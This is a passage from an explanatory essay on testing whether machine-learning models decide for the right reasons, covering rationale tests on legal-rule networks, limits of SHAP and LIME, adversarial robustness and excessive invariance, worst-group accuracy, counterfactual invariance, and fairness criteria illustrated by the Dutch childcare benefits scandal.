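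(The paper's formulas seem to swap the names of imputability and unlawfulness. The test set itself fits imputability as the civil code defines it, with three possible grounds, at least one of which must apply.)

### Why SHAP and LIME missed the problem

Checking which inputs a model relies on might be an easier way to test its rationale. Steging, Renooij and Verheij tried this on the benefit networks in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, using two popular tools, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the inputs, using a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain. LIME makes small changes to a case and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Both tools score each input's impact on the decision.

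SHAP exposed the problem in the networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. Gender and patient type were not among the 20 inputs with the most impact, and distance had about as much impact as the irrelevant numbers.

The networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases scored 60% on the age set and 64% on the distance set, but the SHAP explanations made their rationale look sound. SHAP gave a high impact to every relevant input except gender, whose low score didn't look suspicious because gender only matters for claimants between 60 and 64. Steging and colleagues also checked LIME on fewer cases, and the results didn't contradict SHAP's.

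The tools' impact scores show how much an input matters, while the dedicated tests check whether it affects the decision in the way a condition specifies. A network that pays everyone over 45 relies on age just as a network that pays everyone over 60 does. Distance is even harder to assess from impact scores, because its correct effect reverses with the type of patient. High scores for distance and patient type can result from the right combination of the two or from many wrong ones.

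Bench-Capon ran into a version of this problem in 1993, when he tried to rank the inputs by running a network in reverse, from the decision back to the facts. The four easier conditions showed up clearly, but two of the irrelevant numbers ranked above sex, and distance came out close to neutral. He thought this kind of analysis could help someone check an idea about the rule but was less useful for discovering one.

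### Small and faulty datasets

In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij added a fourth step to the method, retraining on tailored data. They applied the method to Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial. Legal experts had already broken the article into 32 yes-or-no facts, which determine five issues. In this model of the law, there is a violation if all five issues are true.

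The networks trained on 5,000 generated cases had a Matthews correlation of 0.995 on ordinary cases, averaged over 100 runs. They learned the three simple issues almost perfectly. On dedicated sets for the two complex issues, the correlations were 0.931 and 0.949. Retraining on cases where at most one issue was false raised these to 0.983 and 0.991. It also raised the correlation on ordinary cases to 0.999, so improving the rationale doesn't always reduce accuracy.

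Real legal datasets are often small and contain mistakes or gaps, so Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment under these conditions. Tailored data helped most when there were few training cases. It also helped when facts were missing, or when fewer than about 30% of them were wrong. The researchers made the errors by changing facts at random, but acknowledge that changing verdicts or groups of related facts might be more realistic.

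### What the method needs

The main limitation is that the tester must know the correct rationale. Bench-Capon points out that without knowing the rule, nobody could have told that the four conditions his networks learned were incomplete. One objection is that anyone who can write down the full rule can also program it. Steging and colleagues accept that such a program would beat their Article 6 networks on performance, rationale and explainability.

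I think the method is more useful when people know only part of the rule.

In the talk, Steging advises testing what one does know. A lender can't write down everything that makes someone a good borrower, but could still test one requirement, that a larger existing debt should not improve an applicant's chances. Passing shows only that the model satisfies that element. The model may have missed others, or depend on something that never varied in the test. For example, if every test claim for the benefit arrived on paper, the test would not reveal whether the model favors paper forms.

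The evidence also comes almost entirely from small networks and generated data. The legal scholar Dan Hunter objected that Bench-Capon's experiment was not really about law because its cases were drawn from rules. In a 2012 commentary on the experiment, Verheij thinks Hunter overlooked the importance of the result, but agrees that the networks could not handle new circumstances, landmark precedents or the values behind decisions. The tort and Article 6 experiments use real law, but their cases are still generated. Real Article 6 judgments are available online, but legal experts would have to read each one to extract the facts.

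It is also unclear how often real training data would produce such a poor rationale. Steging and colleagues call the ordinary benefit data more realistic because they controlled less of it. But its ineligible claimants fail an average of 4.1 of the six conditions, and few people that far from qualifying would bother to apply. Bench-Capon suggested that most real refusals would involve one or two failed conditions, which would make real files more like the tailored data. He didn't consider this argument conclusive, since it assumes that claimants understand the rules.

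### Extending the method to robustness and fairness

All the elements in these experiments are conditions in a legal rule. In his talk, Steging mentions two wider concerns as reasons for the work: images that a model misclassifies after tiny changes, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 parents. The experiments don't test robustness or fairness, so applying the method to them would extend it.

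Testing a rationale one element at a time requires specifying which elements a correct rationale should exclude, as well as which it should contain. To test whether a model that decides benefit claims relies on a claim being filed on paper, a tester could take a set of paper claims, switch each one to online, and count how many decisions change. The tester doesn't need to know the correct decision for each claim, because the switch shouldn't change any of them. The tester still has to decide which features should make no difference, and what else in the claim should change along with them.

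## How can robustness be stated as a requirement on the rationale?

A robustness requirement needs two rationale elements. The output must stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes, and it must change when a change in a relevant feature alters the right answer. Switching benefit claims from paper to online tests only the first element. A constant function, such as a model that refuses every claim, would pass this test because the switch never changes its output, but it does not satisfy the second element.

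Training can produce a constant function by accident. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with a penalty meant to reduce its reliance on negation words such as "not". When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input.

Researchers have written robustness as a formula in several ways, which differ mainly in the changes they consider.

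### Small adversarial changes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a model give the wrong output. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use the standard measure of robustness to such changes, called robust error:

L_ε(f) = E[ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + Δ) ≠ y} ].

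Here f is the model, x an input with label y, Δ the change to the input and ‖Δ‖ its size. The term 1{…} is 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. An attacker may try every change up to size ε, and the model fails on an input if any of these changes makes its output wrong. Robust error is the share of inputs on which the model fails, and a model is adversarially robust if this share is low.

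There are several ways to measure the size of a change. For an image, one can count the altered pixels or take the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.4 on the largest change lets the attacker make every pixel up to 0.4 lighter or darker.

Khani and Liang use a similar formula for a spurious feature:

E[ max over s′ of ℓ(y, M(z, s′)) ].

The model M receives core features z and a spurious feature, which the attacker can set to any value s′. If the model ignores the spurious feature, its robust error equals its ordinary error. In the earlier example, the core feature is 90% accurate and the spurious one is 95% accurate. The rule that follows the spurious feature has an ordinary error of 5% but a robust error of 100%, because the attacker can always choose the misleading value. The core-only rule has an ordinary error and a robust error of 10%.

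### Models that are too robust

The formula for robust error keeps the label y fixed, which is correct only if no change up to size ε alters the right answer. Otherwise, a model can lower its robust error by keeping its prediction the same when the right answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated it on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5, but excessively invariant models still classified it as a 3. To make such images automatically, they searched for the image of a different digit that was most similar to the original after small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide the changes. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated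 images and 88% of the handmade ones.

One of the tested models was mathematically proven to keep the original, correct label on at least 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated images, its labels matched the original ones 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade images, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof was valid, but the changes it covered included some that had turned one digit into another.

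Models with defences against adversarial examples did worse than an undefended model on images that people had relabelled. The table shows how often three of the models agreed with the new labels. The defences include Binary-ABS and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that an attacker has altered.

| Permitted changes | Undefended model | Binary-ABS | Adversarial training, up to 0.3 per pixel |
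|---|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels | 80% | 47% | 56% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 51% | 8% | 16% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because few images qualified. At 0.3 per pixel, for example, only 21 of the 100 automated changes convinced at least 70% of the people. But the researchers also trained a series of models, permitting larger changes each time, and the models became more robust in the usual sense and worse on the relabelled images.

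Excessive invariance doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy if the training data contain a spurious feature that is hard to alter. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, though presumably a poor one for handwriting in general. Tramèr and colleagues explain the effect with an artificial task, which I have simplified. A core feature is either +½ or −½, and its sign determines the label. A spurious feature is either +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in 95% of the training cases. If an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.99, they can always reverse the core feature's sign but never the spurious feature's. A rule that uses only the core feature then has a robust error of 100%, while a rule that uses only the spurious feature has a robust error of 5%. Training for low robust error therefore selects the spurious feature, even though reversing the core feature's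 sign changes the correct label.

A better measure of size would avoid this problem but is hard to find. In one example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in a photograph counted as the same size of change as adding random noise that people could not see. A suitable measure must place every image closer to images with the same label than to images with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by copying the label of the nearest labeled image. A tester therefore still needs a standard for which changes matter.

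### Changes in the mix of cases

A distribution shift can make a model fail even without an attacker. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the data into groups and measure the risk in the worst one:

R(θ) = max over groups g of E[ℓ(θ; (x, y))], averaged over the cases in g.

Here θ is the model and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output. R(θ) is the highest average penalty in any group. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, worst-group accuracy is 1 − R(θ). When the groups' proportions change but the cases within each group stay similar, overall accuracy can't fall below worst-group accuracy, because it is a weighted average of the groups' accuracies.

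Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to test this. They cut landbirds and waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were against water and 95% of the landbirds were against forest. The bird is the core feature, and the background is the spurious one.

A network trained in the usual way reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% in the worst group. The average stayed high because it weighted the groups by their shares of the training data. Waterbirds on land made up 56 of the 4,795 training images, so misclassifying every image in that group would lower the average by only 1.2 percentage points.

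The groups have to combine the label with the spurious feature. A model that looked only at the background would correctly classify 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds, so a breakdown by type of bird would not reveal the problem. A breakdown by bird and background would show 0% accuracy for waterbirds on land and for landbirds on water. A breakdown by postcode and repayment would expose the lender's postcode rule, because the rule refuses all the applicants in one area who would have repaid.

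Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the worst-group risk directly, which raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9%. The gain was limited because the networks could memorise the training images, leaving almost no training error to reduce in any group. A strong penalty on large weights made memorising harder and raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. A further adjustment for small groups raised it to 90.5%, with an average accuracy of 93.7%.

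Worst-group accuracy is only indirect evidence about the rationale. It can be low because one group contains harder examples, or high even though the background still affects some answers. Someone also has to suspect the spurious feature to form the groups, though the groups needn't be perfect. In a task about hair colour in celebrity photographs, where gender was the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when the groups used gender, 78.9% when they used lipstick and four irrelevant attributes instead, and 37.8% for a similar network trained on average accuracy.

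### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues state a requirement on the rationale itself. A model f is counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except in cases with zero probability. X(z) is the input that would have existed if Z had been z and everything Z doesn't influence had stayed the same. The output must therefore stay the same when Z changes, together with everything Z causes in the input.

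Suppose a model predicts whether readers will find a product review helpful, and its developers don't want the reviewer's sentiment to affect the prediction. A simple test would change "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!". But an enthusiastic reviewer might also write a longer, more detailed review, so the true counterfactual would differ in length and detail too. A counterfactually invariant model can't use any of the detail that comes from enthusiasm, even if that detail makes the review more helpful. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement can exclude information that would be useful in every setting.

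Nobody can observe what the same reviewer would have written in a different mood, so testers can only check counterfactual invariance approximately. One way is to edit the text, as Veitch and colleagues did when they swapped positive and negative adjectives in Amazon reviews. Another is to check for statistical patterns that every counterfactually invariant model must show. These patterns correspond to two common definitions of group fairness. Which pattern applies depends on whether the text causes the label, as when readers judge a review's helpfulness, or the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a star rating. Showing the right pattern doesn't prove that a model is invariant, because the pattern concerns groups of reviews and invariance has to hold for each review.

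The pattern is still useful in training. In one experiment, the researchers attached an artificial marker to "the" and "a" that correlated with the review score. Switching the marker changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels when the penalty was based on the correct pattern, compared with 2.8% at best for the other pattern.

They also trained models on data in which 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones counted as helpful. An ordinary model did worse than chance on data where these rates were 80% and 20%. Models with the correct penalty were more accurate after such shifts, though somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

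### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

An invariance test is suitable only if the feature should not affect the model's prediction. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that many of the features researchers call spurious in language tasks should affect it. One example is negation in natural language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences for MNLI, a popular dataset for this task, often used negation to create contradictions, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it finds "not".

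In one example, the first sentence is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the second is "The differential will not grow". The correct answer is "contradiction". A plain invariance test would remove "not" and require the same answer, but "The differential will grow" agrees with the first sentence. A model that still predicted "contradiction" would pass the test despite being wrong. The test does work for a director's name in a film review, because "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive whoever the director is.

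Joshi and colleagues express the difference with two probabilities. For a feature value x and a label y, leaving out the notation for the rest of the sentence, they are:

PN = P(the label would stop being y if the feature were not x | the feature is x and the label is y)

PS = P(the label would become y if the feature were x | the feature is not x and the label is not y)

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are both about zero for the director's name, so the name is irrelevant. For "not" and the label "contradiction", PN is high but PS is low, because adding "not" often doesn't create a contradiction. For instance, "The shop is not open" follows from "The shop is closed".

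Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, so the less sufficient a feature is, the more spurious it is. They admit that this definition may be too strict for language, since context can change the effect of almost any word. In the terms used so far, "not" is a core feature because it affects the label, and the mistake is to rely on it alone.

PN and PS describe how the correct label responds when a feature changes, so the model's output can be judged against them. The output should depend on "not" in combination with the other words, and never on the director's name. Joshi and colleagues suggest training models to match the PN and PS of each feature, though people would have to label many altered examples.

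Testing whether a model treats "not" as sufficient for "contradiction" requires keeping "not" and changing other words until the correct answer changes. If the first sentence becomes "The differential will always stay the same", then "The differential will not grow" follows from it. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not" would get this wrong.

But changing the other words can introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues showed this with word overlap, another shortcut, in which a model predicts that the second sentence follows from the first if it repeats most of the words in the first. They tested the language model RoBERTa-large on pairs with high overlap where the second sentence did not follow. It got 93.6% right when the pairs came from MNLI but 56.2% when they came from HANS, a set designed to expose the shortcut. The HANS pairs also require understanding constructions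 that are rare in MNLI, such as some uses of the passive voice, so the lower score doesn't measure only reliance on overlap.

Veitch and colleagues treated negation as the attribute to ignore in their MNLI experiment, and Joshi and colleagues object that the correct label can change with it. However, the experiment measured success by worst-group accuracy, which requires correct answers in every group, including sentences that contain a negation and still follow from the premise. It doesn't require the same answer with and without "not". Worst-group accuracy therefore seems a better requirement than invariance for necessary features.

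### Is a fragile feature a wrong reason?

It is tempting to assume that a model fooled by tiny changes has learned something false about its data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it may have learned something true. With labels of +1 and −1, they call a feature f useful if E[y · f(x)] is greater than zero, meaning that it correlates with the label. It is robustly useful if

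E[ min over permitted changes δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

is also greater than zero, meaning that the correlation survives the attacker's worst change. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid such a feature.

To show that non-robust features predict the label, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and chose a new class for each one at random. They altered each photograph very slightly until an ordinary model assigned it to the new class, then relabelled it to match. A photograph of a dog might look unchanged to a person but carry the label "cat". They trained a new model on these apparently mislabelled photographs and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a model trained on the original data.

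In a harder version, the new label depended on the original class, so every dog might be labelled a cat. The visible content of the photographs now consistently indicated the wrong class, but the new model still classified 43.7% of the normal photographs correctly. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also distinguish the classes in normal photographs.

Non-robust features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed some that don't exploit such features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) has since proposed a rival explanation. But the CIFAR-10 results show that a model can be fragile even when the features it relies on are predictive.

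Whether the model's reasons are wrong depends on how the task is defined. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that people always define the task, so it is never inherent in the data. The tiny patterns are core features if the task is only to predict labels for more photographs from the same source, but they are spurious if the label is supposed to depend on what people can see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these patterns because human perception isn't sharp enough or because the patterns are spread across the whole image.

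I think the reply succeeds, but it requires critics of a fragile model to say what they object to. Someone sorting their own holiday photographs may not care that an attacker could fool the model, but a company filtering banned images should, because people will try to get around the filter. Conversely, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is hard to alter but is still a bad reason to call a digit an 8.

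Ilyas and colleagues accept that people choose which changes count as small, and they describe robust training as a way to build human preferences into a model. They conclude that if a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people.

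## How can fairness be stated as a requirement on the rationale?

A fairness requirement can take the same form as a robustness requirement, with a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity in place of the background of a photograph. But the most widely used measures of fairness only compare a model's outputs between groups of people, so a model can satisfy them whatever its rationale is.

### Requirements on outputs

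Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, discuss two of these group fairness measures. Let A be a protected attribute with the values 0 and 1, Y the true label and Ŷ the model's output. Demographic parity requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

For a lender, this means approving the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

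The lender must then approve the same share of the people who would repay in both groups, and also the same share of those who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, compares only the people who would repay.

Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 60 people in group 0 and 30 in group 1 would repay it. The table shows how many people a lender might approve under each requirement.

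| Requirement met | Group 0, would repay (60) | Group 0, would default (40) | Group 1, would repay (30) | Group 1, would default (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 45 | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Equalized odds | 48 | 8 | 24 | 14 |

To meet demographic parity, the lender approves 45% of each group, but it picks people who would repay in group 0 and people who would default in group 1. Hardt and colleagues point out that something like this can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on one group. To meet equalized odds, the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default in each group. Its approval rates are then 56% and 38%, so it no longer meets demographic parity.

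We can't tell from the counts which features the lender used. It could have judged group 0 by repayment history and group 1 by the make of their phones, as long as the phones also produced the 80% and 20% rates. A lottery that gave everyone the same chance would satisfy both requirements too. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the outputs, the labels and the protected attribute. Their method for achieving equalized odds takes an existing score and applies a different cut-off to each group, sometimes with a random element, so it uses the protected attribute directly.

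### Leaving features out

The simplest requirement on the rationale is to withhold the protected attribute from the model, which researchers call fairness through unawareness. It fails when other features reveal the attribute, as the names of women's colleges did in Amazon's hiring tool.

A stronger requirement is to leave out the proxies too, but it is hard to know where to set the cutoff. In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to train models only on features whose correlation with the protected attribute was below 0.10. They had to raise the limit to 0.20 for two datasets because the features were closely tied to race. In one of these, the COMPAS records of US defendants, only three of the seven features passed. The share of people predicted to reoffend still differed by 18 percentage points between African-American defendants and others,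 compared with 13 points in the data.

Removing a proxy can also leave its effects behind. Suppose people with a name common in a minority each have two years less work experience because of how employers reacted to the name. A hiring model that scores people on experience will still penalise them for the name, even if it never receives the name as an input. To cancel the penalty, the model has to add two years back for people with that name, so it needs the name as an input.

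Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, express this as a condition on the model's output R and a proxy P:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

The notation do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p from outside and letting the consequences follow. Leaving the proxy out is enough if it doesn't influence any of the remaining features.

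### Allowing only legitimate causal paths

The condition on proxies allows a protected attribute to affect the output in other ways. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a more sceptical approach, which treats every causal path from the attribute to the output as suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable", a feature that the attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. If any path does not pass through such a variable, the output shows what they call "unresolved discrimination".

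For example, in the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a lower share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department choice, women had a slightly higher acceptance rate. If department choice is a resolving variable, the lower overall rate for women is acceptable.

Whether department choice is a proxy or a resolving variable depends on why women chose those departments. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, accept the choice because it was under the applicants' control. Someone who thinks schools had steered girls away from certain subjects might not accept it. According to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), labelling a feature a proxy or a resolving variable is a deliberate judgement that depends on the situation. Drawing the causal graph shows people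 what they disagree about, but it doesn't settle the question.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues' main requirement exempts no paths. A model is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have treated them the same way had they belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other possible value a′. X stands for the person's recorded features and U for background factors that nobody recorded. Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the output the model would give if A had been a′ and the background factors had stayed the same. This is close to counterfactual invariance, with the protected attribute as the thing that changes.

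Kusner and colleagues illustrate it with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. To work through this by hand, let A be 1 for that group and −1 for everyone else, with equal numbers of each. Let U be aggressiveness, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and suppose that

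X = A + U and Y = 2U,

where X is a person's preference for red cars and Y is their accident risk relative to the average. If the insurer predicts risk from car preference alone, the best linear prediction is Ŷ = X. If it uses both car preference and race, the best prediction is Ŷ = 2X − 2A.

Take a driver with A = 1 and X = 1.5. Checking counterfactual fairness takes three steps:

1. Work out the background factor from the evidence, which gives U = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.
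2. Change A to −1.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on A. The driver's car preference becomes −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

| Prediction | Actual driver (A = 1, X = 1.5) | Same driver in the other group (A = −1, X = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Car preference only, Ŷ = X | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Car preference and race, Ŷ = 2X − 2A | 1 | 1 |
| True risk, Y = 2U | 1 | 1 |

The model that never receives the driver's race still charges for it, because it cannot subtract the effect of race on car preference. The model that receives race can, so a counterfactually fair model may break the rule against using the protected attribute. The requirements on reasons are therefore only roughly ordered from weaker to stronger.

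Including race doesn't always work. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a city predicts arrests from where people live, and police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods because they patrol there more. A model fitted to race and neighbourhood would still depend on race. Their general solution is to estimate U and predict from it and any features that the protected attribute doesn't influence.

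Kusner and colleagues tried this on records of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. One version used only the parts of those scores that race and sex did not predict, and another estimated a hidden "knowledge" variable behind them. Their typical errors (root mean squared error) were 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used everything and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex, so both versions were modestly less accurate. But to test whether predictions would change with a student's race, Kusner and colleagues simulated students from a causal model that they had assumed to be true.

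The main weakness of counterfactual fairness is that it depends on a causal model, and many sets of causal equations fit the same data. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments on every variable could not generally decide between them. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) warns that a notion of fairness at odds with the real causal relationships can mislead, which applies equally to a counterfactually fair model built on the wrong causal graph.

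### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, avoid causal graphs by comparing real people. Their requirement, now usually called individual fairness, is

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′) for every two people x and x′.

M(x) gives the probability of each outcome for person x, D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand. If D is the statistical distance and two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A strict cut-off breaks this rule, because applicants just above and just below it have chances of 100% and 0%. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow models to decide partly at random. Treating everyone identically always satisfies the rule, so they look for the most useful model that does so. (The formula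 also limits how much a small change in the input can alter the output, which connects it to adversarial robustness.)

Dwork and colleagues call choosing the measure d one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) also notes that defining such a measure is not simple for policymakers, and *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal to rely on a human arbiter.

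Individual fairness depends on how well we judge which differences between people matter. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) suggests comparing policyholders by their expected loss, but an insurer has to estimate that loss from features. If the estimate uses car colour, two equally careful drivers with cars of different colours will count as dissimilar, and the unfair price will pass as fair.

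### Which features do people consider fair?

One way to make that judgement is to ask the public. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people in the United States: 196 experienced online workers and a group of 380 that roughly matched the census. They told participants that judges in Broward County, Florida, used a computer program to help decide whom to release on bail. Participants then rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire.

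Among the online workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charges and 94% the defendant's own criminal history. Most considered five of the ten features unfair. For example, 71% objected to education and school behaviour, and 67% to the criminal history of family and friends. They were almost evenly split on personality. The larger sample ranked the features similarly but agreed less.

None of the ten features was a protected attribute, and discrimination wasn't the participants' main concern. In a pilot survey, people most often justified their ratings by whether the feature was relevant to the decision (74% of responses). They also considered whether the information was reliable or private, and whether a person could choose to change the feature. A requirement that covers only protected attributes and their proxies would not address these objections.

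Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also asked participants to rate each feature on eight such properties. A single simple model used these ratings to predict whether a person would call the feature fair, with 88% accuracy for the online workers and 87% for the larger sample. The researchers conclude that people reason about fairness in similar ways but disagree about the facts. However, people may rate a feature as irrelevant because they already dislike it.

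People disagreed most about causal questions, such as whether a feature causes someone to break bail or results from belonging to a protected group. This is a problem for the causal approaches, which need an agreed causal graph to start from.

### Measuring the fairness of a process

In earlier work, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues scored a model's procedural fairness by the share of people who considered all of its features fair to use. Wang and colleagues object that this score assesses the inputs but not how the model uses them. They call a model procedurally fair if it reaches its decisions about similar people from different groups in similar ways.

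This kind of fairness is measured on 100 pairs of people, formed by picking 50 people at random from each group and matching each one with the most similar person in the other group. SHAP explains the model's output for each person, and a statistical test compares the explanations for the two groups. The score is the test's p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the explanations came from the same distribution. A model passes if its score is above 0.05.

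Wang and colleagues tested the measure on one artificial and eight real datasets. Models trained on features with little connection to the protected attribute scored close to 1, except on a small German credit dataset that had few good matches. Models the researchers had made to favour one group scored at most 0.012.

The ordinary COMPAS model, which had access to race, passed with a score of 0.619, but the share of people it predicted would reoffend differed by 24 percentage points between groups. Conversely, a model that favoured men when predicting income failed with a score of 0.012 but narrowly passed the researchers' tests for equal opportunity and equalized odds.

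The score has weaknesses as a measure of fairness. A high p-value can mean that the test used too few pairs, and some of the deliberately biased models looked fairer when Wang and colleagues used fewer pairs. More importantly, the score measures whether a model applies the same reasons to both groups, not whether those reasons are good. A model that penalised everyone equally for their relatives' arrests could get a perfect score, although two-thirds of the online workers in the survey thought that feature unfair. The score also relies on SHAP, which made the faulty benefit networks look sound.

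Wang and colleagues' follow-up, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), studies more systematically how fair processes and fair outcomes interact. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey that covers several such measures, describes the field as still emerging. It also discusses an argument from medical ethics that patients have a right to an explanation when a system allocates scarce resources.

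### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 households in the Netherlands receive a childcare benefit. The tax authority's benefits department used a risk model to select applications for manual review, and nationality was one of the model's inputs. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The department stopped using the model that month.

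Applicants for the benefit had to be Dutch or have a suitable residence status, so the department had a reason to record nationality. The data protection authority objected to its use in the risk model because the department had less intrusive ways of achieving the same purpose. A feature can therefore be legitimate for one decision and illegitimate for another about the same application.

The Dutch finance ministry, the Ministerie van Financiën (2021), endorsed these conclusions. In a letter the following April, the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) identified two indicators through which nationality had entered the model. One recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The other was the age of their citizen service number, which is presumably related to nationality because immigrants get one later in life. Removing citizenship would have satisfied fairness through unawareness but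 left this proxy in place.

Steging's talk described the case as wrong predictions for the wrong reasons, but the model was only one part of it. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, describes accusations that the department enforced the rules rigidly and imposed huge consequences for small mistakes. It notes that the parliamentary inquiry left open whether this treatment affected everyone equally, although other official reports suggested that it might not have. The finding about nationality did not depend on the answer, because the fault was using nationality as a feature.

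### Should outcomes decide instead?

Outsiders often can't find out which features a model uses. According to Amnesty International (2021), neither the parents nor journalists, politicians or regulators could get meaningful information about the Dutch risk model. Hardt and colleagues give outsiders' lack of access to features as a reason to judge models by their outputs, which are easier to check. They add that looking at the features requires subjective interpretation or causal assumptions, and the disagreements in the bail survey support this point.

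They also argue that equalized odds gives decision-makers an incentive to collect better features. A lender that predicts repayment poorly for one group can't turn that group away and keep its high accuracy on the other, so it bears more of the cost of its own uncertainty.

A model can harm a group without using any obviously bad reason, which is perhaps the strongest argument for looking at outcomes. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that consistent rules can disadvantage some groups disproportionately, and that criteria of merit partly reflect the opportunities people have had. Data analysis can also make almost any feature look relevant, so a requirement to use relevant features may be too easy to meet.

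These are good reasons to check outcomes, but they don't show that outcomes are enough. Hardt and colleagues themselves prove that situations that seem to differ in fairness can produce identical statistics. Kilbertus and colleagues show that situations with and without unresolved discrimination can do so even when the statistics include every feature and everyone agrees which features are resolving. Their proof relies on causal relationships that don't show up in the correlations, for example because two effects cancel out exactly. This would be rare in nature, but they argue that it arises easily in models that people design. The hiring model that adds back two years of experience is designed to cancel an effect in this way.

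Judging fairness by outcomes requires subjective choices too. In the loan example, someone has to choose between demographic parity and equalized odds, because the lender that met one failed the other. Equalized odds also relies on the labels being correct, although past discrimination may have shaped them.

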